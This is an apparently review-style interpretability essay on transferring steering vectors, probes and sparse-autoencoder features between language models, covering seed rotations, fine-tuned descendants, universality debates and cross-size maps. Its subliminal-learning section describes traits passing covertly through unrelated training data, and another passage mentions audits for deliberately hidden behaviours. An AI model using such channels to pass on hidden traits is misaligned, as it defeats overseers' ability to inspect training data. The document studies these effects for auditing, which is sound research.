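The near-complete match that McCann found between different seeds' dictionaries is hard to reconcile with a random rotation at all. A match required only a cosine similarity above 0.5, but the average best match at Pythia's intermediate layers was 0.91 to 0.93, before any rotation. That is far too high. With 4,096 random directions to choose from in 512 dimensions, the best match for any given direction would have a cosine of about

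√(2·ln 4096 ÷ 512) ≈ 0.18

A decoder has to reconstruct activations where they lie, so if the second seed's activations are a randomly rotated version of the first's, its decoder directions should be rotated too. The two dictionaries should then match only at chance level until the rotation R is applied. This conflicts with McCann's account, in which the decoders align across seeds while the encoders read from rotated coordinates.

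A simpler explanation is that all the autoencoders started from the same random directions and, with so little training text, stayed near them. The dictionaries would then resemble each other because of their shared starting point, not because the language models had learned the same features. The paper doesn't state how McCann initialized the autoencoders, so this is a guess. Training the autoencoders from different seeds and measuring the cosines again after applying R would settle it. If the rotation account is right, the match should be poor before applying R and good afterwards.

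Results from a single language model add to the suspicion. EleutherAI trained two autoencoders with different seeds on the same layer of Pythia-160m, and only 53% of the features counted as shared. The criterion was stricter, requiring cosine similarities above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder, but it would still be odd for autoencoders trained on separate models to agree better than autoencoders trained on the same one.

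Even if the matching dictionaries are an artifact, the case against copying a steering vector unchanged still holds. That would weaken the evidence that models trained from different seeds learn similar features, but not the evidence that they use different coordinates.

### "Inverted" steering vectors

McCann tested copied steering vectors on Pythia, using mean differences from layer 3 of the first seed. One vector contrasted positive with negative sentences, another contrasted large with small numbers, and a third changed which of two names the model favored. Each vector was computed from 20 sentences per class. The transfer ratios of 1.8 to 10 mentioned earlier come from these vectors and compare total changes in the predictions.

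The measurements don't support McCann's description of this transfer as "inverted", with the vectors working with the opposite sign, because KL divergence is never negative and can't show whether sentiment went up or down. A reversal doesn't follow from the theory either. The copied vector would reliably reverse a behavior only if it pointed nearly opposite to the native one, with a cosine close to −1. A random rotation in 512 dimensions gives a cosine near 0, so the vector should push sentiment slightly one way or the other and otherwise disturb the model in unrelated ways. The paper also doesn't compare the copied vectors with random vectors of the same length.

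The toy model result is more informative because McCann measured task behavior there and the seeds in this test shared frozen input and output weights. A vector that shifts the model's count of nesting depth worked almost perfectly when copied, with a transfer ratio of 1.02 at one strength. The shared output weights read depth directly, so every seed has to represent it in the same place. A vector that suppresses the "invalid" signal needed about four times the strength in the other seeds. The third vector, which amplifies a signal about closing brackets, had no effect in its own seed at low strength but cut accuracy by 18 points in the others. McCann also counts this as inverted, although there was no effect in the original seed to invert.

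Sharing even some weights can keep some directions the same across models. The depth vector still worked when copied because the models shared the weights that read it, even though the layers in between had trained separately.

The obvious next experiment is to rotate the Pythia steering vectors using R before adding them. The paper's abstract states that a Procrustes fit transfers steering vectors between independently trained models, but the paper reports no such test at Pythia scale. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the work, McCann predicts that rotating the steering vectors will improve results, and lists this among the predictions that could prove the account wrong if they fail. McCann's R maps the other seed's activations into the first seed's coordinates, so transferring a steering vector from the first seed to the other requires the inverse, Rᵀ.

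### Early and late in one training run

Two checkpoints of the same run (copies of the model saved at different points in training) are an intermediate case between separate seeds and identical models. McCann compared one Pythia seed at step 3,000 and at step 143,000, the end of training. At layer 3, an autoencoder scored 0.907 on activations from its own checkpoint and −0.86 on activations from the other. Rotation raised the second score to 0.73.

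The fitted rotation R had a distance of 16.81 from the identity, about half the value for separate seeds. McCann interprets this as half the possible drift, but the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is a more useful measure. The distance implies that the diagonal entries of R sum to about 371, and dividing by 512 gives an average cosine of 0.72, compared with roughly 0 for separate seeds. If the fitted rotation is accurate, a typical direction kept most of its orientation through the last 98% of training. A steering vector from step 3,000 might still have a good part of its effect at the end, even though the copied autoencoder failed completely, because steering needs only one direction to be right and reconstruction needs the whole activation.

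Later checkpoints should be even closer. In the toy model, an autoencoder copied between the checkpoints at steps 30,000 and 58,000 explained 90% to 95% of the variance without rotation, and at least 98% with it.

The toy checkpoints also show a weakness in using the distance of R from the identity to measure drift. At the input, this distance was 10.4, close to the 11.3 expected of a random rotation, even though the copied autoencoder worked well there. The distance is probably large because the inputs, with nine meaningful tokens and six dimensions for position, occupy at most about 15 of the 64 dimensions, and the fit can rotate the others arbitrarily without affecting the error. The same effect could make the drift in Pythia look larger than it is for directions the model uses.

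The Pythia comparison covers one seed, one layer and one pair of checkpoints. In the post, McCann calls it the most dubious part of the experiment.

### Models with a common ancestor

A fine-tuned model starts with the coordinates of the model it was trained from, and fine-tuning should change them little. Rotating the residual stream leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along a pure rotation, and plain gradient descent in small steps would not rotate the model at all. Adam can rotate it somewhat, but fine-tuning is short compared with the original training, so there is less time for rotation to build up.

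Results from sparse autoencoders support this. McCann cites *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, in which Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that an autoencoder trained on a base model's residual stream can work in the chat version after light additional training. McCann's own autoencoders scored below zero when moved between models with the same architecture and training data but different seeds. Unlike those models, the base and chat models share starting weights.

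The clearest recent example with steering vectors involves small reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studies how to reduce needless reflection, in which a model keeps doubting and rechecking its work. The usual method, SEAL, finds paragraphs containing words such as "wait" or "verify" and takes the mean difference between activations at the start of those paragraphs and at the start of ordinary ones.

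Zhuang and colleagues found 541 places where a keyword marked reflection in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and had the model continue ten times from just before each one. None of the ten continuations reflected at 292 of these places, so most of the keyword matches marked reflection that had occurred by chance in sampling. They kept the 36 places where at least eight of the ten continuations reflected, removed directions that mainly carried the content of the question, and computed a new vector. Subtracting this vector at layer 20 of 28 makes the model reflect less.

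They then added the vector unchanged to two other 1.5-billion-parameter models, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning and DeepScaleR. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | No steering | SEAL vector | Filtered vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (source) | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 81.6% |
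| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6% | 75.2% | 81.2% |

The copied vector also changed the intended behavior. The average number of reflection words per answer fell from 76.9 to 39.8 in Nemotron and from 35.1 to 14.5 in DeepScaleR.

Shared starting weights explain the transfer better than the shared architecture and similar training data to which Zhuang and colleagues attribute it. NVIDIA and the DeepScaleR team both made their models by training the DeepSeek model further with reinforcement learning. The Pythia seeds had the same architecture and even the same data, but their coordinates still didn't match.

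Part of the accuracy gain may come from shorter answers rather than better reasoning, though. Answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, and a vector that shortens the reasoning lets more of them finish within the limit. Length limits can greatly affect accuracy in these models. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the unsteered source model's accuracy was 18.2% instead of 60.8%. The experiment also included no vectors computed in Nemotron or DeepScaleR themselves, so we can't calculate a transfer ratio or tell how much better, if at all, native vectors would have done.

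*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compares transferred steering vectors with native ones, which were trained on the receiving model. The vectors come from reinforcement learning on math problems instead of a mean difference, and one is added at every layer. Researchers swapped them among base, instruction-tuned and math-tuned versions of the same model and calculated what share of the native vectors' gain the transferred ones produced. In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, vectors from the instruction-tuned version produced 38% of the native gain, and vectors from the math-tuned version produced 32%. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, vectors from the instruction-tuned version produced 28%. The highest share for a base model was 74%, with vectors from the math-tuned version in another group of models.

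These ratios are well above the few percent that a random rotation would allow, but copying still usually lost more than half of the benefit. Fine-tuning evidently changes the vectors' directions, how later layers respond to them, or both. A safety team that moves a vector from a base model to its chat version can expect some effect but still has to measure its size.

### Comparing a model with its ancestor

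Because a model and its fine-tuned copy share coordinates, researchers can also subtract one's activations from the other's to see what fine-tuning changed. The same subtraction between models trained from separate seeds would mostly reflect mismatched axes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in the differences between the original and fine-tuned models, which researchers can interpret to work out the subject.

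Shone and Dunlap (2026) conclude in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning also reuses functions that individual neurons acquired in pretraining. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so they treat it as a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts. Their work, from Anthropic's fellowship program, compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that researchers had deliberately trained to have them.

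The numbering of neurons is as arbitrary as the coordinates of the residual stream. Neuron 900 in a layer of a fine-tuned model started as neuron 900 in the same layer of its base model, but neuron 900 in a model trained from another seed may have an unrelated function. An audit that compares neurons by number therefore works only when the auditor has the model that the audited one was fine-tuned from.

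### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass between models with a common starting point through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. In one experiment, they told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers that contained no mention of owls. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same original model, the student, on the numbers. When asked for its favorite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

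The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models. This suggests that the pattern in the numbers depends on the particular weights, since any capable student should have been able to pick up a hidden message about owls.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result for small training steps, and a simplified version shows the role of the shared start. Let the student have the original weights θ, and let the teacher have weights θ + εΔ, where Δ is the change that gave it the trait and ε is small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about ε·JΔ, where J is the matrix that records how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A student trained to imitate those outputs takes a step proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with the teacher's own change is

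Δ·(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. Whatever the input is about, imitation moves the student toward the teacher's weights or leaves it no further away. If the student starts from other weights, it has a different matrix J′, the product becomes (J′Δ)·(JΔ), and that can have either sign. Its outputs also differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait, which adds further changes to the step.

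Subliminal learning and copied steering vectors both require that a change expressed in one model's coordinates be meaningful in the other's, although subliminal learning involves training and so isn't a test of copying. It also shows that product names don't reliably indicate which models share initial weights. Among the OpenAI models that Cloud and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, but the smaller models released under the same names could not pass traits to their larger namesakes. Cloud and colleagues cite an OpenAI developer who said that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had the same initial weights. Anyone who plans to copy an intervention into a new model first needs to know which weights that model's training started from, and developers of closed models rarely publish this.

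## Whether independently trained models learn the same features

An intervention can be translated to a new model only if that model has something that corresponds to it. The universality hypothesis holds that separately trained networks come to represent the same concepts in similar ways. Researchers use the term for claims that vary widely in strength.

If strong universality holds, all capable models learn the same list of features, and a good autoencoder would recover that list from any of them. A researcher could then label a feature once and edit its counterpart in every later model. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that plans to list every feature in a model, for instance to check that it will never lie, seem to assume that such a list exists.

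Under weak universality, individual features can differ between models as long as a simple map connects the spaces they lie in. The best evidence for it comes from models trained on no shared text. Zhou and colleagues fitted a rotation between their English and French models, and at layer 8 it ranked the correct counterpart of an activation first in 98.1% of cases. Neither a general affine map nor a small neural network did better. Weak universality would be enough to translate steering vectors between models, even if no two feature dictionaries matched.

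Skeptics deny both versions. They argue that features depend on the tool and the training run, and that any remaining resemblance comes from shared architecture and shared text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models, but 0.864 between randomly initialized ones. It concludes that learning makes representations less alike. The untrained score is a reason to be cautious about CKA, but it doesn't settle whether trained models learn the same features. Two texts that share many words will probably have similar activations in any random transformer, so the untrained score could reflect word overlap, while the lower trained score could reflect an imperfect similarity in how the models represent meaning.

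### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for convergence. Huh and colleagues argue that images and captions record the same world, so models that get better at either should approach the same statistical model of that world. They propose three reasons for this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A larger model is more likely to be able to express the best representation. Deep networks also favor simple solutions, which keeps large models from learning needlessly complex ones.

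For one idealized kind of model, they derive where convergence would end. If a model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs, the dot product of two representations approaches, up to a constant,

f(a)·f(b) = ln[P(a, b) ÷ (P(a)·P(b))]

This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, is high when a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. If each occurs 10% of the time and they occur together 4% of the time, it is ln 4, or about 1.39. If every event had exactly one image and one caption, these probabilities would be the same for images and captions, so an image model and a text model would agree on every dot product. Ignoring the constant, their representations would then differ only by a rotation or reflection, and a Procrustes fit would translate any steering vector perfectly. Real captions leave out much of what an image contains,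 and Huh and colleagues accept that the derivation doesn't strictly apply to such captions.

The first of the three pressures is also weaker than it looks. A network can multiply its activations by any invertible matrix and undo this in the next layer without changing its output, so even a very demanding task does not determine the distances between activations. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) solves a simplified linear network and shows that separately trained models can reach identical representations, but that most of the solutions with the lowest possible loss lack this property. If real models converge, part of the reason must be which of the equally good solutions training tends to reach.

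### What the alignment scores measure

The main evidence from Huh and colleagues is a measure of shared neighbors. For each of 1,024 image–caption pairs from Wikipedia, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared in both sets. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that fewer than two neighbors in ten matched on average. That is still well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance.

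*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but notes that there is no consensus on what models converge to. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) question the measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They show that two unrelated sets of activations have a CKA above zero, and that this baseline grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. Wider models therefore look more alike. Deeper models do too, because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and a high score is more likely with more pairs.

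To correct for chance similarity, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image, and counted only similarity above the level that the shuffled data produced. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured similarity by shared neighbors instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart the items are.

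Shared-neighbor scores can overstate how similar two models are when the pool of items is small, because an item may have the same nearest neighbors in both models only because the pool contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the pool from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the image–text score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of text models and pairs of image models held up under the same test, so this result does little to weaken the idea that language models resemble each other.

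In the newest paper, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute parts of both critiques. They show that correcting a maximum over layers can remove a trend. For the first LLaMA models, the correction changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from properties of each model alone. At a fixed layer, corrected CKA kept the direction of its trend with language-model size. They also attribute at least part of Koepke and colleagues' collapse to scale, because the ten nearest items in a larger pool lie much closer together. They consider it an open question whether models converge on distances as well as neighbors.

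Neither outcome would guarantee that interventions transfer. Transferring a steering vector requires a linear map between the two models' activations. If one model's distances are a curved function of the other's, every item can have the same neighbors in both models even though no such map exists. But on a small sample, a linear map is too easy to find, which is one reason Yao and colleagues argue that the Platonic hypothesis can't be assessed until its supporters specify what counts as the same representation. With 500 texts and 4,096 dimensions, some linear map will normally turn one model's activations into any 500 target vectors, even random ones, so a good fit is informative only on texts not used in the fitting.

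### Retraining the dictionary

These studies compare how models arrange inputs, whereas feature editing depends on individual directions. Two models' feature lists can differ because the models differ or because the autoencoders do. Training an autoencoder twice on the same model, changing only the seed, measures how much of the difference comes from the autoencoder.

Paulo and Belrose did this for several models. Because features have no natural order, they first had to pair up the two dictionaries, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose features A and B in one dictionary have these cosine similarities with X and Y in the other:

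| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Taking the best pair first would match A with X and leave B with Y, for a total of 1.00. The Hungarian algorithm matches A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.65. Paulo and Belrose ran the matching once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both runs matched it to the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

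Dictionaries of 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and dictionaries of about 33,000 on Pythia-160m shared 42%. (An earlier post by EleutherAI, where both researchers work, gave the 53% cited above for a similar experiment.) Smaller dictionaries and longer training increased the overlap, while allowing more features to be active at once reduced it. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the others.

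Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a second model used that description to predict where the feature would be active with 86.5% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. A clear description therefore doesn't show that a feature will reappear in another dictionary. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses.

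Paulo and Belrose also suspect that a shared seed helped produce an earlier result in which features from adjacent layers matched well. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed. This makes it more plausible that a shared seed also explains McCann's suspiciously similar dictionaries.

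### Stable features and shared subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more consistency. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features and a different seed, on layer 7 of GPT-2, and estimated that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

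Their higher figure doesn't contradict the 30% for Llama. The dictionary was an eighth of the size, the model was much smaller, and a match required similar decoder directions only. The type of autoencoder also matters, as their results for GPT-2 show:

| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
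| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each feature. The older ReLU design gives the most repeatable features but reconstructs activations less accurately. More training makes TopK features more repeatable only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

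Sparse autoencoders can also reconstruct well long before they learn repeatable features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes small training runs in which reconstruction seemed to have converged while decoder directions from different seeds were hardly more alike than chance. *Position* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that suitable architectures and training can make features consistent, and that interpretability research should prioritize this consistency.

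Gerasimov and colleagues tested which features matter in GPT-2 by removing random groups of them from the reconstruction and passing the result back into the model. They removed four unstable features for each stable one, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words.

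This result is encouraging for anyone who edits features, but it concerns average performance. A feature for a rare and dangerous behavior would also add little to average prediction error, so a low average effect isn't a good reason to ignore a feature.

Unstable features may still reflect something real. For example, one dictionary could have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are also at right angles to one another. No direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so no features would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7, even though the two dictionaries span the same space.

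Gerasimov and colleagues created this situation in artificial data. They built activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a learned feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also described the unstable features of other runs well. The unstable features' effective dimension was about 60% of the full space, and a subspace that large would capture roughly 60% of the squared length of even a random direction, so this is weaker evidence of a shared subspace than the same agreement would be for a narrow one. If the runs do share a subspace, an edit to all of it might be repeatable across runs, even though an edit to one unstable feature isn't.

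### Retraining the model

Work comparing separately trained language models began with neurons. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues looked for pairs of neurons with correlated activations across GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They reported evidence that some neurons are universal, meaning that similar neurons appear across the models. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so later studies compared autoencoder features instead.

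Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested weak universality on pairs of models that share a tokenizer. They matched each feature with the one in the other model whose activity correlated most with it on the same tokens. Then they asked whether matched features had similar arrangements in the two spaces, using two measures:

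- Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds linear combinations of each model's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible across the matched features, and averages those correlations. It ignores rotation and stretching.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between features in one model with the corresponding distances in the other. It ignores rotation, but stretching some directions more than others lowers the score.

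The SVCCA similarity between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. The RSA similarity was only 0.195, compared with less than 0.001 for random pairs. These scores suggest that mapping one space onto the other requires stretching as well as rotation.

Similarity also varied by concept. Between layers of two small Pythia models, emotion features had an SVCCA of 0.83 and country features had 0.72. Between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, country features scored 0.39, which was not clearly better than random pairing (p = 0.07). Some of these groups were small, with 24 emotion features in Pythia and 21 country features in Gemma.

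The high scores cover only a minority of features. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several features matched the same one, which typically left about 20% of pairs. Their results support weak universality for features that already respond to similar words, but don't show whether it holds for the rest. The results don't support strong universality, since Lan and colleagues say that many features are specific to one autoencoder.

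Comparisons of this kind also mix variation from retraining the autoencoder with variation from retraining the model. Suppose two autoencoders trained on one model share 42% of their features, and autoencoders trained on models from two different seeds share 35% after a rotation. Retraining the model would then account for only 7 percentage points of the mismatch, because 58% of features already failed to match within a single model. Without the within-model figure, a reader might attribute all 65 points to differences between the models. McCann avoided this problem by running a single autoencoder on both Pythia seeds, so retraining the autoencoder can't explain why the correlations there stayed modest after rotation, though a poor autoencoder might.

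Another solution is to train one dictionary on several models at once. Váradi and Kmetty (2026) do this for BERT models trained independently from different seeds, with a joint TopK autoencoder that uses Procrustes rotations to relate the models. *SharedSAE* (2026) extends the idea to language models with different tokenizers. It splits each text only where all the models' tokenizers place a token boundary, so that every model has an activation for the same span. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but SharedSAE uses all the models together to select the active features. Half the time, it uses only one randomly chosen model, so that the dictionary can later work with a single model.

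A joint dictionary removes the need to match features between models, but it can't show by itself that the features are universal, because it forces all the models to use the same list. A feature on that list might describe one model well and another badly. To check, researchers can measure how much worse the joint dictionary reconstructs each model's activations than a separate dictionary of the same size would, and test whether editing a feature has similar effects in each model.

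### Whether matched edits have matching effects

Even within one model, two matched features can differ enough to change the effect of an edit. At the 0.7 threshold, the second feature has a component of length 0.7 along the first and a component of length √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.71 perpendicular to it. An edit with the second feature therefore pushes the activation about as strongly in an unrelated direction as in the intended one. The unrelated part may be harmless or may change something else the model does. Pairs with cosines above 0.95 are much safer to substitute for each other, but the perpendicular component can still be almost a third as long as the feature.

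A second difficulty is that dictionaries may draw feature boundaries differently. One may have a general feature for words that start with L, while another has a similar feature that leaves out "lion", which has been absorbed into its own feature. Turning off the general feature would then affect "lion" only in the first dictionary.

A fair test of feature edits across two models would match the edits by side effect and compare them on each input, as with steering vectors. It would also include unmatched features that are active about as often as the matched ones. Most studies that match features across models don't run this test.

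In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained further on math by reinforcement learning. They used crosscoders, which are autoencoders trained on both models' activations together. Features specific to one of the two models reappeared when they changed the crosscoder's random seed. But in 100 paired tests, removing those features had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of random changes of the same size. A test of that size could miss a small effect, but a feature can be repeatable without causing the behavior.

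*Signal in the Noise* found that changing a concept can have similar side effects in independently trained models. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so directions for unrelated concepts overlap, and changing one concept can disturb another. The study mapped this interference in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small and designed interventions from the patterns the two models shared. These interventions also shifted the behavior of much larger Llama and Gemma models in predictable ways, which suggests that the interference is not just an accident of each training run.

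But the transfer to the larger models required no access to their internals, so it did not test editing matched features in them. Shared patterns of language use in the training text could produce similar associations in all of these models even if their internal directions had little in common. Someone planning a feature edit may want to check a larger model for unwanted effects found in a small one, including effects that seem unrelated to the feature's meaning.

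## Translating interventions between smaller and larger models of one family

Models of different sizes usually differ in width, so a steering vector can't be copied unchanged from one to another. Belonging to the same family doesn't give them common coordinates either. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested subliminal learning with a cat-loving Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher. A student that started as a copy of the same model showed the trait 65.7 percentage points more often than before. In Qwen2.5 students of four other sizes, the change was between −3.7 and +0.7 points.

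An alignment map can connect smaller and larger models, and it is easiest to fit within a single family because those models usually split text into the same tokens.

### Fitting the map

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and record their activations at every token.
2. Choose a layer in each model, either at the same relative depth or by testing which layers' activations correlate best.
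3. Fit the matrix M and the constant b that best predict the larger model's activations from the smaller one's.
4. Multiply the steering vector by M, leaving out b.
5. Rescale the result to a standard length, then test a range of strengths in the new model.

The third step is ordinary regression, usually with a penalty on large entries in M (ridge regression). If A and B hold the two models' centered activations, with one row per token, the solution is

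M = BᵀA·(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Unlike a Procrustes rotation, M can connect spaces of different widths.

The penalty keeps the map from fitting noise, but it also weakens directions in which the smaller model's activations vary little. If the squared activations along a principal direction sum to S, the penalty multiplies the map's output for that direction by S/(S + λ). With λ = 100, this factor is 0.99 for a direction with S = 10,000 and 0.5 for one with S = 100. A steering vector made of equal parts of both will therefore tilt toward the first when mapped, and rescaling it to restore its length doesn't correct the tilt.

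### Joining two half-models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They trained an upward map U and a downward map D together, using the loss

‖U(h_A) − h_B‖² + ‖D(h_B) − h_A‖² + α‖D(U(h_A)) − h_A‖² + α‖U(D(h_B)) − h_B‖²

where A is the smaller model. The first two terms measure how well each map predicts the other model's activations. The last two measure how closely a round trip returns to its starting point, and α = 1 gave a good balance. For a fixed layer in the smaller model, they picked the layer in the larger one with the highest SVCCA similarity, which paired layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B.

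To test the maps, they ran one model's early layers, translated the activations, and fed them into the other model's later layers to produce a prediction. The table shows the next-token loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct token.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Small to large | Large to small | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
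| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues call these losses close to those of the original models, which is generous, because every combination of two half-models predicted worse than either model alone. The gap was smallest for GPT-2 small to medium, whose loss was within 0.01 of the smaller model's. Going from Gemma 2B to 9B gave a loss 0.92 higher than the larger model's, so the typical probability of the correct token was about 60% lower. But uniform guessing over Gemma's vocabulary would give a loss of more than 12, so the maps carry most of the information the later layers need.

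Probes transferred well between the two Pythia models. Chen and colleagues passed the larger model's activations through the downward map and applied a probe trained on the smaller model, which amounts to Sadeghi and Becker's rule for probes. Averaged over eight classification datasets, this probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features also worked on most datasets, but did poorly on those about code and language. Retraining them on the larger model fixed this but required labeled examples for that model.

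### Steering a model into another language

In the main steering test, Chen and colleagues steered Gemma 2 to respond in one of 20 European languages when the prompt didn't ask for a particular language. For each language, they computed the mean difference between the model's activations on text in that language and on the English version. They then set each activation's component along this vector to its average value on text in the target language. After translating a vector to another model, they recalculated that average in the new model, so they still needed some text in the target language to set the steering strength.

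The table shows the percentage of responses in the intended language for six of the languages. Without steering, almost none were.

| Language | 2B, native | 2B, translated from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, translated from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Danish | 42 | 25 | 65 | 14 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |

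Greek is the most informative failure. Vectors derived from each model work in that model, so both have a usable direction for Greek, but the map from 2B to 9B doesn't turn one into the other. This is probably because Chen and colleagues fitted the map on OpenWebText, which is mostly English web pages. Languages that appear more often in OpenWebText tended to transfer better.

Averaged over all 20 languages, vectors translated from 9B to 2B produced the intended language in 29% of responses, compared with 54% for native 2B vectors, a transfer ratio of 0.54. The ratio from 2B to 9B is 0.71, but is hard to trust because many of the native 9B vectors barely worked. The native French vector succeeded in 9% of responses and the translated one in 69%. The nine languages with native scores of 9% or less are consecutive in alphabetical order of their codes, from French (fr) to Romanian (ro). The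 low scores therefore look more like a fault in one batch of runs than a property of Gemma.

Vectors for formatting instructions, such as writing in capital letters, transferred less well between the chat versions of the same models. No translated vector did better than the native one, and vectors moved from smaller to larger models were generally weak. Chen and colleagues suspect that the map was again the problem. They computed these vectors at the last token of a chat prompt, which comes after markers for the start and end of a turn, but the text used to fit the map contained no such markers. Some instructions also had only about ten pairs of examples, so their vectors were noisy before translation.

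### What a narrower model can't reach

Suppose a larger model in the toy network's family has three entries per activation, and the best map from the smaller network to the larger one sends (x, y) to (x, y, x + y). The sentiment vector (2, 1) becomes (2, 1, 3). Every translated vector has a third entry equal to the sum of the first two, so they all lie in one plane. If the larger network represents another concept along (1, 1, −1), which is at right angles to this plane, no vector in the smaller network will translate into it.

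A linear map from a narrower model to a wider one can reach only part of the wider model's activation space. Activations have 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so vectors translated from the 2B model lie in a subspace with at most 64% of the 9B model's dimensions. This is a fairly mild restriction for a typical vector, since a random direction in the 9B model would have a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with its closest approximation in that subspace.

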